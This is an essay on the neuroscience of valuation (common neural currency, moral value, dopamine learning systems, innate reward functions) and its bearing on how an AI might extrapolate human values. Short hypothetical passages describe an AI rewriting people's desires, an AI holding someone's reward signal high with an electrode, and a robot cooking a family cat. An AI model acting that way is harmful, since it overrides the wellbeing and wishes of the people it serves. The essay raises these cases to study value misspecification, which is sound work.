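Critics reply that people often choose without calculating the value of their options. One of their examples is the policy gradient, a kind of learning algorithm that adjusts the probability of each action according to the rewards that follow. In rock, paper, scissors, it may learn to play each move a third of the time, and it then chooses using these probabilities without calculating a value for each move. People also use shortcuts, such as comparing two cars on safety and looking at the price only if they are about equally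 safe.

Sripada accepts that people do both, but argues that value is still involved. A policy gradient uses total reward, on a common scale, to adjust its probabilities during learning. Similarly, people seem to learn which shortcuts to use in which situations by weighing accuracy against time and effort. This is a good defence of the idea that value guides behaviour, but it is less helpful for reading values from the brain. If people use the common scale only during learning, or only to choose a shortcut, there may be no overall value for each option in the brain when they decide. A researcher could still fit a utility model to their choices, but the fitted values might not correspond to anything they computed.

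Sripada also distinguishes the common currency from utility in economics. An economist's utility function summarizes consistent preferences. A value signal in the brain is a mechanism that can influence choices even when they are inconsistent, so finding one would not show that the person has a consistent utility function.

### Whether moral value is on the same scale

Most of the evidence for a common currency comes from studies of things people want for themselves. A specification of idealized values must also include what people think is right, and experiments on moral value have given conflicting results.

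In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, Shenhav and Greene (2010) scanned 34 people while they judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save a larger group. The researchers varied the size of the group and the probability that its members would die if nobody intervened. Multiplying these gives the expected number of lives at stake, so 20 people with a 50% chance of dying count as 10 lives. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum correlated with this expected number, much as it does with expected winnings in a gamble. Activity in the right anterior insula correlated with the probability. In *What's right for me* (2010), Shenhav told the Harvard Gazette that life-and-death decisions seem to depend on brain structures that first evolved for choices about things like getting calories.

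Ugazio and colleagues point out that the expected number of lives is the same for everyone who reads the scenario. Two people may both understand that 10 lives are at stake but disagree about whether that justifies a killing. Brain activity that tracks the expected number of lives may therefore reflect the scenario's arithmetic rather than how much the person cares about the result.

In *Moral transgressions corrupt neural representations of value*, Crockett and colleagues (2017) offered participants money in exchange for painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to someone else. Most required more money to shock the other person than to shock themselves. Those who showed this preference most strongly had a weaker response in the dorsal (upper) striatum to money earned by harming others. The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, responded to profit from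 harming others but not to profit from harming oneself, and its activity tracked how blameworthy the harmful choice was. Its connection with the striatum also changed with the moral decision. Crockett and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex reduces the striatum's value signal for money earned by harming others.

These results suggest that moral concerns and money can affect the same signal, but the signal in the striatum was a response to money. Ugazio and colleagues say this type of experiment measures how a moral setting changes the value of a material good, which may differ from the value of the moral good itself. Brain activity may also differ because people represent their own pain differently from another person's.

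Ugazio and colleagues therefore designed a moral task without money to match their task about francs and delays. The 25 participants, all students, decided whether to end a coma patient's life support and use the organs to save between one and ten other people. The number of people saved corresponded to the sum of money, and the patient's criminal record, from none to serial killer, corresponded to the delay. The researchers fitted models with the same structure to both sets of choices. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ) tracked the fitted moral values, while activity in the vmPFC tracked the financial ones.

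This is direct evidence against a single scale, but the two tasks differ in more than morality. Only one involves other people, and the TPJ is active in many tasks that involve thinking about other minds. Ugazio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiment which difference matters. They also accept that people may process moral and material values separately and then compare them. Doctors and governments have to make such comparisons whenever they decide how much to spend on saving a life.

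### Comparing moral and perceptual choices

The newest experiment matches its tasks more closely. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, showed 53 students in Zurich pairs of pictures from a set of 73, some depicting robbery, domestic abuse or gun violence. Participants chose the picture that showed the more severe moral violation in half of the 320 trials, and the picture that covered more of a grey background in the other half. The pictures and button presses were the same in both tasks, and moral severity was unrelated to picture size.

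The researchers had collected each person's ratings of the pictures beforehand, and used these to set the difficulty of each trial. They defined conflict as 100% minus the difference between the two pictures, so two crimes rated 60% and 56% have a conflict of 96%. They then fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence that builds up, with some random variation, until it reaches a threshold. In the version that fitted best, the average speed of the build-up is

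*δ* = *kE*

where *E* is the difference between the pictures and *k* is how efficiently the person uses it. (This *k* has nothing to do with impatience.) In the moral task, the difference ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points, so evidence built up seven times as fast in the easiest trials as in the hardest.

The same version of the model fitted both tasks best. People who used evidence efficiently in one task tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.45), and people who waited for more evidence before answering in one task tended to wait for more in the other (0.54).

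Brain activity was much less similar. As moral conflict increased, activity rose in the rear part of the right TPJ, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) and in an area on the upper inner side of the frontal lobe. As perceptual conflict increased, activity rose in visual areas and fell in the left TPJ and the front part of the right TPJ. No region responded significantly to both kinds of conflict. The opposite responses in the right TPJ came from neighbouring areas that did not overlap, so they do not show that the same neurons responded in opposite ways.

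Zhu and colleagues present these results as evidence for a specialized moral system and against a common neural currency. The experiment does show that one mathematical model can describe two kinds of decision that involve different brain activity. Fitting a utility model to moral choices therefore does not establish that the vmPFC computes the result.

It is not a strong test of a common scale for value, however, because the size of a picture is not something participants wanted more of. A person could have a single scale for money, food, friendship and justice, and still use different brain areas to judge which of two pictures is bigger. Testing for that scale would require comparing moral choices with choices about other things people value. The main analysis was also about conflict, which depends on how close two options are, so two trivial offences can produce as much conflict as two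 terrible ones.

Zhu and colleagues partly addressed this in a further analysis, which looked for activity that varied with the severity rating or the size of the chosen picture. They found no significant response in the vmPFC or striatum. But participants were still saying which act was worse, not choosing an outcome that they or anyone else would receive. The finding is good evidence that people can make moral comparisons without strongly engaging the usual valuation regions, but it doesn't show what happens when they act on those comparisons.

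Zhu and colleagues suggest that the valuation regions become involved when people trade moral considerations against money. This would explain the results of Crockett and colleagues. It would only partly explain those of Shenhav and Greene, whose participants also made trade-offs, but between lives. If the suggestion is right, an AI that looked for moral values in the vmPFC would find them mainly when a person was weighing them against something else. It could miss convictions that the person will not trade.

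### How the other options change the signal

Even for ordinary goods, a value signal may depend on what else is available. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it cannot use one fixed scale that covers both snacks and houses with any precision. Divisive normalization is a model of how neurons might deal with this limit. The firing rate for an option is

*R* = *R*max × *V* / (*σ* + sum of all values on offer)

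where *R*max is the highest possible rate, *V* is the option's value, and *σ* is a constant that controls how quickly the rate approaches its maximum. The sum includes the option itself.

Suppose *R*max is 100 spikes per second and *σ* is 10. When an option worth 10 is offered with an alternative worth 20, the firing rate for the first option is 100 × 10 / (10 + 30), or 25. When the alternative is worth 70, the rate is 100 × 10 / (10 + 80), or about 11. The rate falls by more than half even though the person values the option as much as before.

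The better option within a menu still has the higher firing rate, but the order can reverse when options from different menus are compared. An option worth 20 beside an alternative worth 70 produces a rate of 20, lower than the 25 for the option worth 10 in the first menu. An AI that ranked options by firing rates recorded on different occasions would put these two in the wrong order.

Normalization can also make choices less consistent. Muehlhauser and Helm note that firing rates vary randomly and therefore expect a model of choice to need some randomness too. For example, two options worth 10 and 12 produce rates of about 31 and 38 on their own, but only 10 and 12 when a third option worth 68 is added. Because the two rates are now closer together, the same amount of random variation will more often put the option worth 10 ahead of the one worth 12.

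In principle, an AI could correct for the effect of the other options on a firing rate. In the first example, the alternative has a rate of 50, so the two rates add up to 75. Given *R*max and *σ*, the AI can calculate that the values add up to 10 × 75 / (100 − 75), or 30, and that the first option is worth 25 × 40 / 100, or 10. It needs a separate rate for every option the person is considering, which an fMRI signal does not provide. It also needs *σ*, because doubling *σ* and all the values leaves every rate unchanged. This is one reason why firing rates are not a ready-made unit for comparing different people's values.

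Some changes in the signal reflect real changes in valuation, and the AI would have to decide whether to correct them. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) compared fixed values for a set of items with values the researchers revised from one choice to the next. The revised values explained people's choices better, and activity in the vmPFC tracked them even after the researchers controlled for the fixed values. If choosing an item changes how much a person values it, someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later value belongs in the specification.

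These signals can therefore give a specification a correlate of how much a person currently values the available options. This could help predict the person's choices, including some they have not yet faced. But it is a poor starting point for idealization because a total value does not include the reasons behind it. A scan of Yudkowsky's Fred, who wrongly believes that box A holds the diamond, would presumably show a high value for box A. To work out that he would want box B if he knew more, an AI would also have to know that he values the box only for the diamond.

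## Three learning systems and the search for a hidden utility function

Theories of learning help explain where the brain's value signals come from. They distinguish three ways a brain can come to value an action: through a built-in reaction, a record of past results, or a prediction of what the action will lead to. Because these can disagree, a person with consistent goals may still choose inconsistently. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser hoped to find a consistent utility function behind people's choices. That function would belong to one of the three systems.

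### Learning from prediction errors

In the simplest theory, an animal stores a value *V* for each action and corrects it after every attempt. If the reward is *r*, then

*δ* = *r* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + *αδ*

Here *δ* is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate, *α*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each error moves the stored value.

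Suppose a rat gets a piece of cheese worth 10 each time it presses a lever. The stored value starts at 0 and *α* is 0.5. The first press produces an error of 10, so the value rises to 5. The second produces an error of 5, so the value rises to 7.5. The third raises it to 8.75. The rat learns less from each press because the cheese surprises it less.

Many rewards arrive only after several steps. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives a common version of the rule for such cases, in which the error is the reward plus the stored value of the next step, minus the stored value of the current one. A step that leads to a valuable one therefore gains value even if it brings no reward itself. Computer scientists developed this method, called temporal difference learning, in the 1980s to train machines.

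In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as the equation predicts. Dudhabhate and Costa recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) that between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived (a positive error). They did not change their firing for a fully expected reward (zero error), and they fired less when an expected reward failed to appear (a negative error). The pattern is clearest in neurons that send dopamine to the ventral striatum.

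Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts food, it normally learns little about a second cue added to the first, because it already expects the food. When researchers used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue.

### The dispute over dopamine

Other findings fit the theory less well. Dudhabhate and Costa note that some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and that some forms of learning depend on dopamine but involve no reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events followed which. Under the theory, the earlier cues should have gained value. Instead, the rats learned to associate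 those cues with the later events, whether or not the events had any value.

In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative, which *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarizes as the claim that dopamine conveys a causal association rather than a prediction error. In the standard theory, the animal predicts forward from a cue, whereas in this model a reward prompts it to learn which events came before. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, food follows 50 times, and food never comes without the bell. The bell is followed by food only half the time, but an animal that looks back from the food would find that the bell came before every meal.

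*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers new evidence for this alternative. The researchers taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. Mice that waited about 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed only 8.8, so both groups took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after fewer trials in the 600-second group, 3.6 instead of 36. The standard theory can describe these results with a higher learning rate for that group, but the backward-looking model also explains why the rate should rise in proportion to the wait.

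Qian and colleagues, however, interpreted their results as support for forward prediction. When they weakened a learned association by giving animals extra rewards, rewards with no cue weakened it more than rewards that followed a different cue. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, in which case the second cue would have protected the association with the first. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either improve the standard theory significantly or abandon it.

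If the critics are right, an AI that treated dopamine as a measure of unexpected reward could make the serious mistake of concluding that a person valued an event when their brain had only registered a clue about what leads to what. The three kinds of valuation depend less on how this dispute is resolved, because much of the evidence for the distinction between them comes from behaviour.

### Three ways to value an action

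Pavlovian valuation relies on built-in reactions. Animals approach things like food and withdraw from things like pain, whether or not this helps. In one experiment from the 1980s, animals kept approaching food even though it moved away when they approached and came closer when they backed off.

Model-free valuation uses the stored results of past actions. In the lever example, the rat needs only one number for the lever, so the method takes little computation, but the number doesn't show what the lever delivers or why that was worth having.

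Model-based valuation predicts what an action will lead to and then evaluates those outcomes. In symbols,

*V*(action) = sum of *P*(outcome | action) × *U*(outcome)

where *P* comes from the animal's model of how the world works and *U* is the utility of each outcome to the animal at that moment. This is flexible but expensive. With ten options at each of five steps, a thorough planner would have to consider 100,000 sequences.

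Now suppose someone poisons the cheese, so that it is worth −10, and the rat learns this away from the lever. The model-free value of pressing is still 8.75, because the rat has not pressed the lever since. The model-based value is −10, because the rat expects the lever to deliver cheese and has updated the value of cheese. If the rat presses anyway and eats the cheese, the error is −18.75 and the stored value drops to about −0.6. A model-free learner has to experience the bad outcome before it can correct the value, and one experience corrects it only partly.

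Experimenters use a milder version of this test, called devaluation, to find out whether an animal is acting out of habit or pursuing a goal. Dudhabhate and Costa note that devaluing a reward also immediately reduces the dopamine response to it. This fits poorly with the idea that dopamine belongs to a purely model-free system, whose values should change only with new experience.

### The two-step task

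In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that separates planning from habit in people. Seventeen participants each completed about 200 trials. In each trial, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own pair of new symbols 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. Participants then chose a symbol from the pair they had reached and either won money or did not. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so participants had to keep learning.

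The most informative trials are those in which someone wins after a rare transition. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a blue pair and symbol B to a pink pair, and every option currently has a value of 0.5. A participant picks A, lands unexpectedly on pink and wins a reward worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a simple model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.75 and picks it again. A model-based learner raises the value of the winning pink symbol to 0.75 and recalculates:

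*V*(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

*V*(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-based learner therefore switches to B, which is the better route to pink.

Participants did some of both. They tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, but this tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which the value of each option is

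*V* = *w* × *V*(model-based) + (1 − *w*) × *V*(model-free)

The median *w* was 0.39, so model-free values had a weight of 61%. In the example above, a person with the median *w* would still pick A. They would switch only if their *w* were above about 0.71.

Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based valuation, although they had expected it to follow only model-free prediction errors. People whose choices showed more planning also had a larger model-based component in the right ventral striatum. The vmPFC showed a similar but weaker mixture. Daw and colleagues concluded that the results challenge the idea of a separate model-free learner.

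### Habits or misunderstandings

A person who misunderstands the two-step task may seem to be acting from habit. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that such misunderstanding explains much of the apparent model-free learning. They had noticed odd results in their own task and suspected that participants were confused, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave reasons for the rare transitions. Participants flew on a magic carpet in one version and travelled by spaceship in another. The probabilities were the same as in the original task.

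Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, compared the fitted weights.

| Version of the task | Median model-based weight | Range for the middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 17 people | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Replication with abstract instructions, 206 people | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet story | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship story | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

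They also simulated learners that only planned, but with a mistaken idea of the task. One of these learned at a rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. Because a win after a rare transition barely changed its values, it was less likely to switch than a planner that learned equally from both kinds of transition. The standard analysis classified it as partly model-free, although it had no model-free component.

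The story instructions do not always have such a strong effect. A preregistered replication of the magic carpet version with 59 people again found a mixture of planning and habit, with significantly lower model-based weights than in the original experiment. Excluding participants who failed a question about the rules made no meaningful difference. However, a later analysis of brain activity identified flaws in earlier reports of a mixed signal in the ventral striatum, and with corrected methods it found no model-free prediction errors there. People clearly can plan in this task, but how much model-free learning contributes is still uncertain.

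The answer affects what an AI would have to correct. If a person repeats a bad choice out of habit, the AI must decide whether the habit should count as part of what they value. If they repeat it because they misunderstand the situation, more knowledge would fix the problem, as it would for Fred and the diamond.

### Learning not to harm others

In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each used these systems to explain moral judgment. In Cushman's account, people evaluate an act both by the outcomes they expect and by a value stored for the act itself. Pushing someone has usually ended badly, so it carries a strongly negative value even on a footbridge where it would save five lives. The stored value would also explain why many people find it distressing to shoot someone with a gun they know to be fake. Crockett gave the Pavlovian system a role as well. It may stop people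 from thinking a plan through once they reach a step that harms someone, such as the victim's death in the footbridge case. Both accounts offer a mechanism for the conflict between emotion and reasoning in Greene's theory.

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) looked for model-free learning about harm with a two-step task that ended in either a painful electric shock or no shock. In some blocks the participant received the shocks, and in others a stranger did. Across 36 people and 9,792 choices, the average model-based weight was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger.

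The difference came from trials that followed a shock. Participants were more likely to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves, even if the shock had followed a rare transition and the choice was still a good one. After trials without a shock, they treated the two cases alike. They are therefore unlikely to have just cared less or paid less attention when the stranger was at risk, although Lockwood and colleagues do not rule out other explanations.

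They also compared learning with moral opinions. People who more strongly rejected harming an innocent person to help others were more model-free when protecting the stranger. The correlation was 0.37 in an exploratory analysis, which is modest support for Cushman's and Crockett's accounts. Another result fits those accounts less well. Participants judged 23 harmful acts that differed in how much suffering they caused and how unpleasant they would be to perform. The theory links model-free learning to a dislike of the act itself, but several measures of model-free learning were associated with sensitivity to suffering, and none was significantly associated with sensitivity to the act.

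Studies of how people learn to earn rewards for others have produced different results. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, Huang, Du and Zhen (2026) asked 92 adults to choose spaceships that took them to planets with changing rewards. Planning earned more points in this version of the task, unlike in the standard one. Participants won an average of 662 points for themselves and 624 for an anonymous stranger. Planning and past rewards both influenced their choices less when they played for the stranger. The difference in planning was smaller among people who gave more weight to others' interests on a separate measure. An earlier study by Navidi and colleagues found no difference in planning, but in that study the other person was in the room and evaluating the participant's performance.

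Preventing pain and earning points are different tasks, so these results may all be correct. Together they suggest that concern for others can affect both habit and planning. It can make people quick to drop an action that has hurt someone and willing to think harder on someone else's behalf.

### Muehlhauser's proposal

Economists and decision theorists often define rational choice using the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. People regularly violate the axioms. Muehlhauser, drawing on a 2011 chapter by Dayan, proposed that this happens because the brain values options in three different ways, the valuations conflict, and all of them affect the final choice.

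Muehlhauser thought that on reflection he might reject his model-free and Pavlovian valuations as crude substitutes that evolved because full planning is too demanding. An AI could then set them aside and extrapolate from model-based valuation, which looks more like the product of a utility function. The function would be hidden only in the sense that the other two systems interfere with the behaviour it would otherwise produce.

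A consistent utility function would at least give a machine something it could satisfy. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that no machine can create a world that satisfies incoherent preferences, and that a machine told to satisfy people's desires might rewrite the desires instead if that were easier. Muehlhauser said that nobody yet knew how the systems combine, or whether model-based valuation really uses a coherent utility function, and he called the idea only "a little promising".

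Suppose, for example, that a diner's planning gives fruit a value of 10 and cake a value of 6. Seeing the cake adds a Pavlovian value of 8 to it, while seeing the fruit adds nothing. The diner chooses fruit from a printed menu, but when a waiter wheels over a trolley with both desserts on it, the cake is worth 14 and the diner chooses that. From the choices alone, the diner seems to have no stable preference. An AI that could measure the Pavlovian contribution would subtract 8 and find that the planned values were the same in both cases.

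However, having several systems does not by itself make choices inconsistent. If the cake always received the same extra 8, the totals would be 14 and 10 in every setting, which would be a consistent utility function. The inconsistency arises because the extra value appears in only one setting. An AI could also remove the inconsistency by adding the 8 everywhere, and the diner would then always choose cake. Consistency is therefore no reason to prefer the planned values. Muehlhauser's reason was that people would endorse them on reflection, which is a normative assumption.

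### Love, friendship and the other two systems

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the proposal because it was so convenient. Keeping only the part of the mind with a coherent utility function would make CEV much easier, but he imagined someone then announcing that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

The worry is plausible. A person may visit a sick friend after working out that a visit would help, but much of friendship involves no such reasoning. People feel warmth when they see a familiar face, or call the same friend every Sunday without considering what the call will achieve. The preferences people form by planning may also be a poor guide to what they enjoy. If much of the fun in life comes from instinct and habit, a world built entirely from people's plans might satisfy every stated goal and still be dull.

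A good reply is that an AI can ignore the influence of a Pavlovian reaction on someone's choices and still protect the reaction as something that person values. For example, a parent who thinks carefully about the future may want to keep feeling spontaneous affection for their child, in which case the model-based utilities already include that affection. In Huang and colleagues' study, participants who cared more about others also planned relatively more for them, which suggests that other people's welfare can be one of the outcomes people plan for.

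But the reply works only for attachments that the person has represented as outcomes. Someone may never have thought about how much the Sunday call matters until it stops. The aversion to repeating harmful actions in Lockwood and colleagues' experiment is a harder case. Abandoning a good choice after one unlucky result is a mistake if the goal is to minimize shocks, but a disposition to quickly drop whatever has just hurt someone may be part of what makes a person decent. An AI that treated the model-free contribution as noise would remove the mistake and might also remove the disposition.

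### Why the systems are hard to separate

Muehlhauser's method also requires a way to isolate model-based valuation, and the evidence that the systems interact makes this difficult. Daw and colleagues reported a mixed signal in the striatum, although the later analysis casts doubt on it. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) recorded from single neurons in rats and found that dopamine neurons respond to cues that researchers had never paired with a reward, so the animal could only have inferred their value. The neurons responded to inferred and stored value in the same way.

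Researchers also don't agree on which brain regions do what. Lockwood and colleagues list the caudate, a part of the striatum, among the regions that model-based learning engages more, but Huang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that associates it with model-free decisions. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) argue in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide how people divide control between planning and habit. A weight that an AI estimated in one setting might therefore be wrong in another.

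Planning may even depend on stored values. Chess programs often search a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a learned estimate, because they cannot search to the end of the game. Someone choosing a career can imagine the first years in some detail, but probably judges the rest by how well similar things have gone before. If human planning works like this, an AI that deleted all the model-free values would also delete the estimates that plans depend on.

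Natural selection acted on the behaviour that all the systems produced together, which is another reason to doubt that any one of them is trustworthy by itself. If reflexes reliably keep people away from cliff edges, the planning system can undervalue that danger with little harm. A utility function taken from the planning system alone would then be wrong about falling. The systems may correct one another in many such ways, and a coherent set of values extracted from one of them could leave those corrections out.

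### Where planning takes its utilities from

Even a perfect separation would leave a more basic problem. In the formula for model-based valuation, planning supplies the probabilities and does the arithmetic, but it takes *U* as given and can't show whether *U* is right. If cheese has a utility of 10, a good planner finds the best way to get it, and if the utility is −10, the same planner finds the best way to avoid it.

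In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants Steve dead because he hates him. Fred may plan the murder carefully, predict every consequence correctly and follow the plan without interference from habit, so his choice would be fully model-based. A Pavlovian recoil from violence might be the only thing holding him back. Under Muehlhauser's rule as it stands, the AI would discard the recoil and keep the plan. To get the result Yudkowsky wants, it would have to extrapolate further and use Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing.

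Utilities also vary with a person's condition. Dayan describes them as sensitive to motivation, so food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. A coherent planner could therefore have one utility function before dinner and another after it. The AI could treat hunger as part of the outcome and value "cheese when hungry" separately from "cheese when full". Anger, grief and addiction are harder to handle, because the AI must first decide whether its plans should respect the state as a circumstance or ignore it as a distortion.

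Muehlhauser's appeal to reflection does not fully avoid this problem. When people reflect on which of their valuations to endorse, they probably imagine outcomes and evaluate them, as in model-based valuation. They would then be relying partly on its utilities to decide whether to trust those same utilities. Some of the utilities must ultimately come from whatever the brain treats as rewarding before any learning, and people can plan very well to obtain those rewards without ever asking whether they are worth having.

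## The innate reward function as a target for value learning

A newborn baby finds milk rewarding and pain unpleasant before it has learned anything about either. The brain assigns these rewards by a rule called the reward function, and people acquire many of their other values by learning what leads to reward. An AI could try to learn this rule instead of the habits and plans that develop from it. The rule is an attractive target because it exists before upbringing, false beliefs and bad habits have affected the person.

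### Rewards and the values people learn from them

*AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning. The function assigns positive values to food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative values to injury and illness. It does not include ice cream, books, sports or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value them. The definition specifies "innate" because learned values also influence later learning. For example, a child who has come to value a friend's company may then come to value the street where the friend lives.

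Butlin regards the reward function as a person's most fundamental values, because their other values depend on it and on their circumstances. For example, if twins with the same reward function both find company rewarding, but one grows up next to a football pitch and the other next to a chess club, one might come to love football and the other chess. An AI that knew their reward function could work out that each would probably have loved the other's game had they swapped homes, which is the kind of prediction idealized extrapolation needs.

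But people also care about the particular things they have learned to love. If the reward function responds only to friendly company in general, an AI that maximized reward could replace someone's oldest friend with a slightly more entertaining stranger. Most people would object, and their objection does not seem mistaken.

### Whether a high-reward life would be good

Butlin proposes testing any set of values that an AI might learn by asking whether a life that scored highly on those values would be good for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good, so Butlin uses a list of goods that many of them accept, including pleasure, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. Butlin is also wary of any set of values that gives a high score to life in the Experience Machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies convincing experiences of things that never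 happen.

The reward function covers the list fairly well. A high-reward life would contain plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also contain good relationships, provided that people get high social rewards only from real friends and family. Knowledge and achievement seem more likely to be missing. But psychologists argue that people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore and play, and some researchers propose that this is partly because the brain rewards progress in learning. If they are right, a high-reward life would include gaining knowledge and developing abilities.

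A simulation that Sotala (2016) describes in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* shows why evolution might build in such a reward. For the first half of their lives, the simulated agents could move about but could do nothing to increase their fitness, which roughly means their success in leaving descendants. The researchers looked for the best reward function by the rule

best *r* = the *r* with the highest *E*[*F*(*h*)]

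where *r* is a reward function, *h* is the life history of an agent that has it, *F* is the fitness that results, and *E* is the average over the environments the agents may encounter. The best function rewarded agents during "childhood" for practising simple behaviours that they would need as adults.

The same rule is a reason for caution, because evolution favours reward functions that increase fitness in the environments where a species evolved. Following such a function may lead to a poor life in a modern city, and need not have been good for the individual even in the original environment.

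Butlin has three doubts of a different kind. In a typical computer simulation, the agent receives its reward from outside as a number, but an animal's brain has to generate a reward signal from sights, smells and other sensations. The computer scientist Andrew Barto therefore compares the theory's "agent" to a little person inside the mind, for whom the rest of the brain is part of the environment. On this view, an electrode that set off the reward signal could produce a high-reward life.

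Researchers also disagree about how pleasure relates to reward. If the two are the same, the Experience Machine would provide a highly rewarding life as long as it was pleasant. This does not follow if pleasure is only one kind of reward, or a signal of reward.

Finally, people may not have a single reward function. Their habits and plans come from different learning systems, and each system could use its own. The whole framework may also be a poor model of human learning. Some researchers think that reward, for people, is achieving goals they have acquired, such as seeing their children flourish. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, objects that this leaves the origin of the goals unexplained. People presumably learn new goals, and that learning needs an objective, which the goals were supposed to provide.

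### Wanting, liking and brain stimulation

Even a simple reward such as food involves two processes that can change independently. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls them wanting, which is close to appetite or craving, and liking, which is close to how pleasant something tastes. Sotala describes an experiment with rats, which normally dislike and avoid intensely salty tastes. When the rats were short of salt, they began to want it before they had tasted it in that state. Remembered pleasure cannot explain this, because salt that strong had been unpleasant before. Once the rats tasted it, they liked it too. Other interventions can suppress wanting without affecting liking, or suppress liking without affecting wanting.

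An AI that aimed at reward would have to choose between wanting and liking. Sotala favours liking, arguing that wanting something without liking it resembles a compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

Whichever signal the AI maximizes, its best strategy is probably to act on the brain directly, as Muehlhauser and Helm warned in the case of pleasure. Suppose that an evening with friends raises a person's liking signal to 10, and an electrode can hold it at 100. An AI that counts only the signal will choose the electrode and leave the person in permanent bliss, with no reason to get up. If the AI maximizes wanting instead, the person will crave something intensely all the time and may enjoy nothing. In both cases, the person's friends no longer affect the signal. The argument requires only that the AI can push the signal higher than ordinary life does.

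Counting the things that normally cause reward, such as food and friends, and ignoring the signal is an incomplete solution, because innate circuits respond to cues that other things can also produce. An artificial sweetener, for example, tastes like sugar. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests that people have innate detectors for other humans that respond to cues such as faces and speech sounds. He worries that an AI with similar detectors might care about the welfare of teddy bears. Researchers could, in principle, list everything that triggers a circuit, but the list would not show which items are the real thing and which only produce the same cues.

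De Font-Reaulx offers a way to make this distinction. He compares reward signals to the visual signals that the brain uses to estimate how far away an object is. Someone who knows about an optical illusion can discount those visual signals. In the same way, he argues, reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which the mind tries to estimate and pursue. Reward from an electrode would be misleading evidence, so a rational person would not seek it out. People can also correct the estimate by thinking, so someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

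On this theory, learning from prediction errors can still find the right values, but only if each event's average reward signal equals its basic value. Suppose that basic value depends on how healthy a food is, so that an apple is worth 3 and a doughnut 1, but the reward signal responds to sugar, so that it is 2 for the apple and 6 for the doughnut. As the person eats more of each, the learned values will approach 2 and 6 instead of 3 and 1.

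This is a plausible explanation of why people turn down the electrode. It also means that an AI should not maximize the innate reward function, but treat it as just one source of evidence about the target. The AI would still need a way to tell when that evidence is misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation, so identifying it would not show that it is worth pursuing. In one of his examples, a man called Kurt optimizes for holiness, and we could fully explain his psychology even if nothing in the world is holy.

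### Shared emotions and learned concepts

Other writers have proposed targets that include more of what people learn. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural development. For the shared values, they use seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend mostly on structures deep below the cortex.

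Sarma and Hay would have an AI use these emotions as an initial guess about what people value, rather than simply satisfy the emotions. The AI would then refine that guess by observing behaviour. With a better initial guess, it could learn from fewer examples and do less damage while learning. They imagine a household robot that cooks the family's cat because it knows the family needs nutritious meals. A robot that began with some idea of care and social bonding would be less likely to make this mistake.

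They also hope that many conflicts will turn out to be superficial. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and the other wants Italian food because of the noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both. This works when the underlying desires are compatible. But rage is also on the list, and if two people each want to dominate the other, no option will satisfy both.

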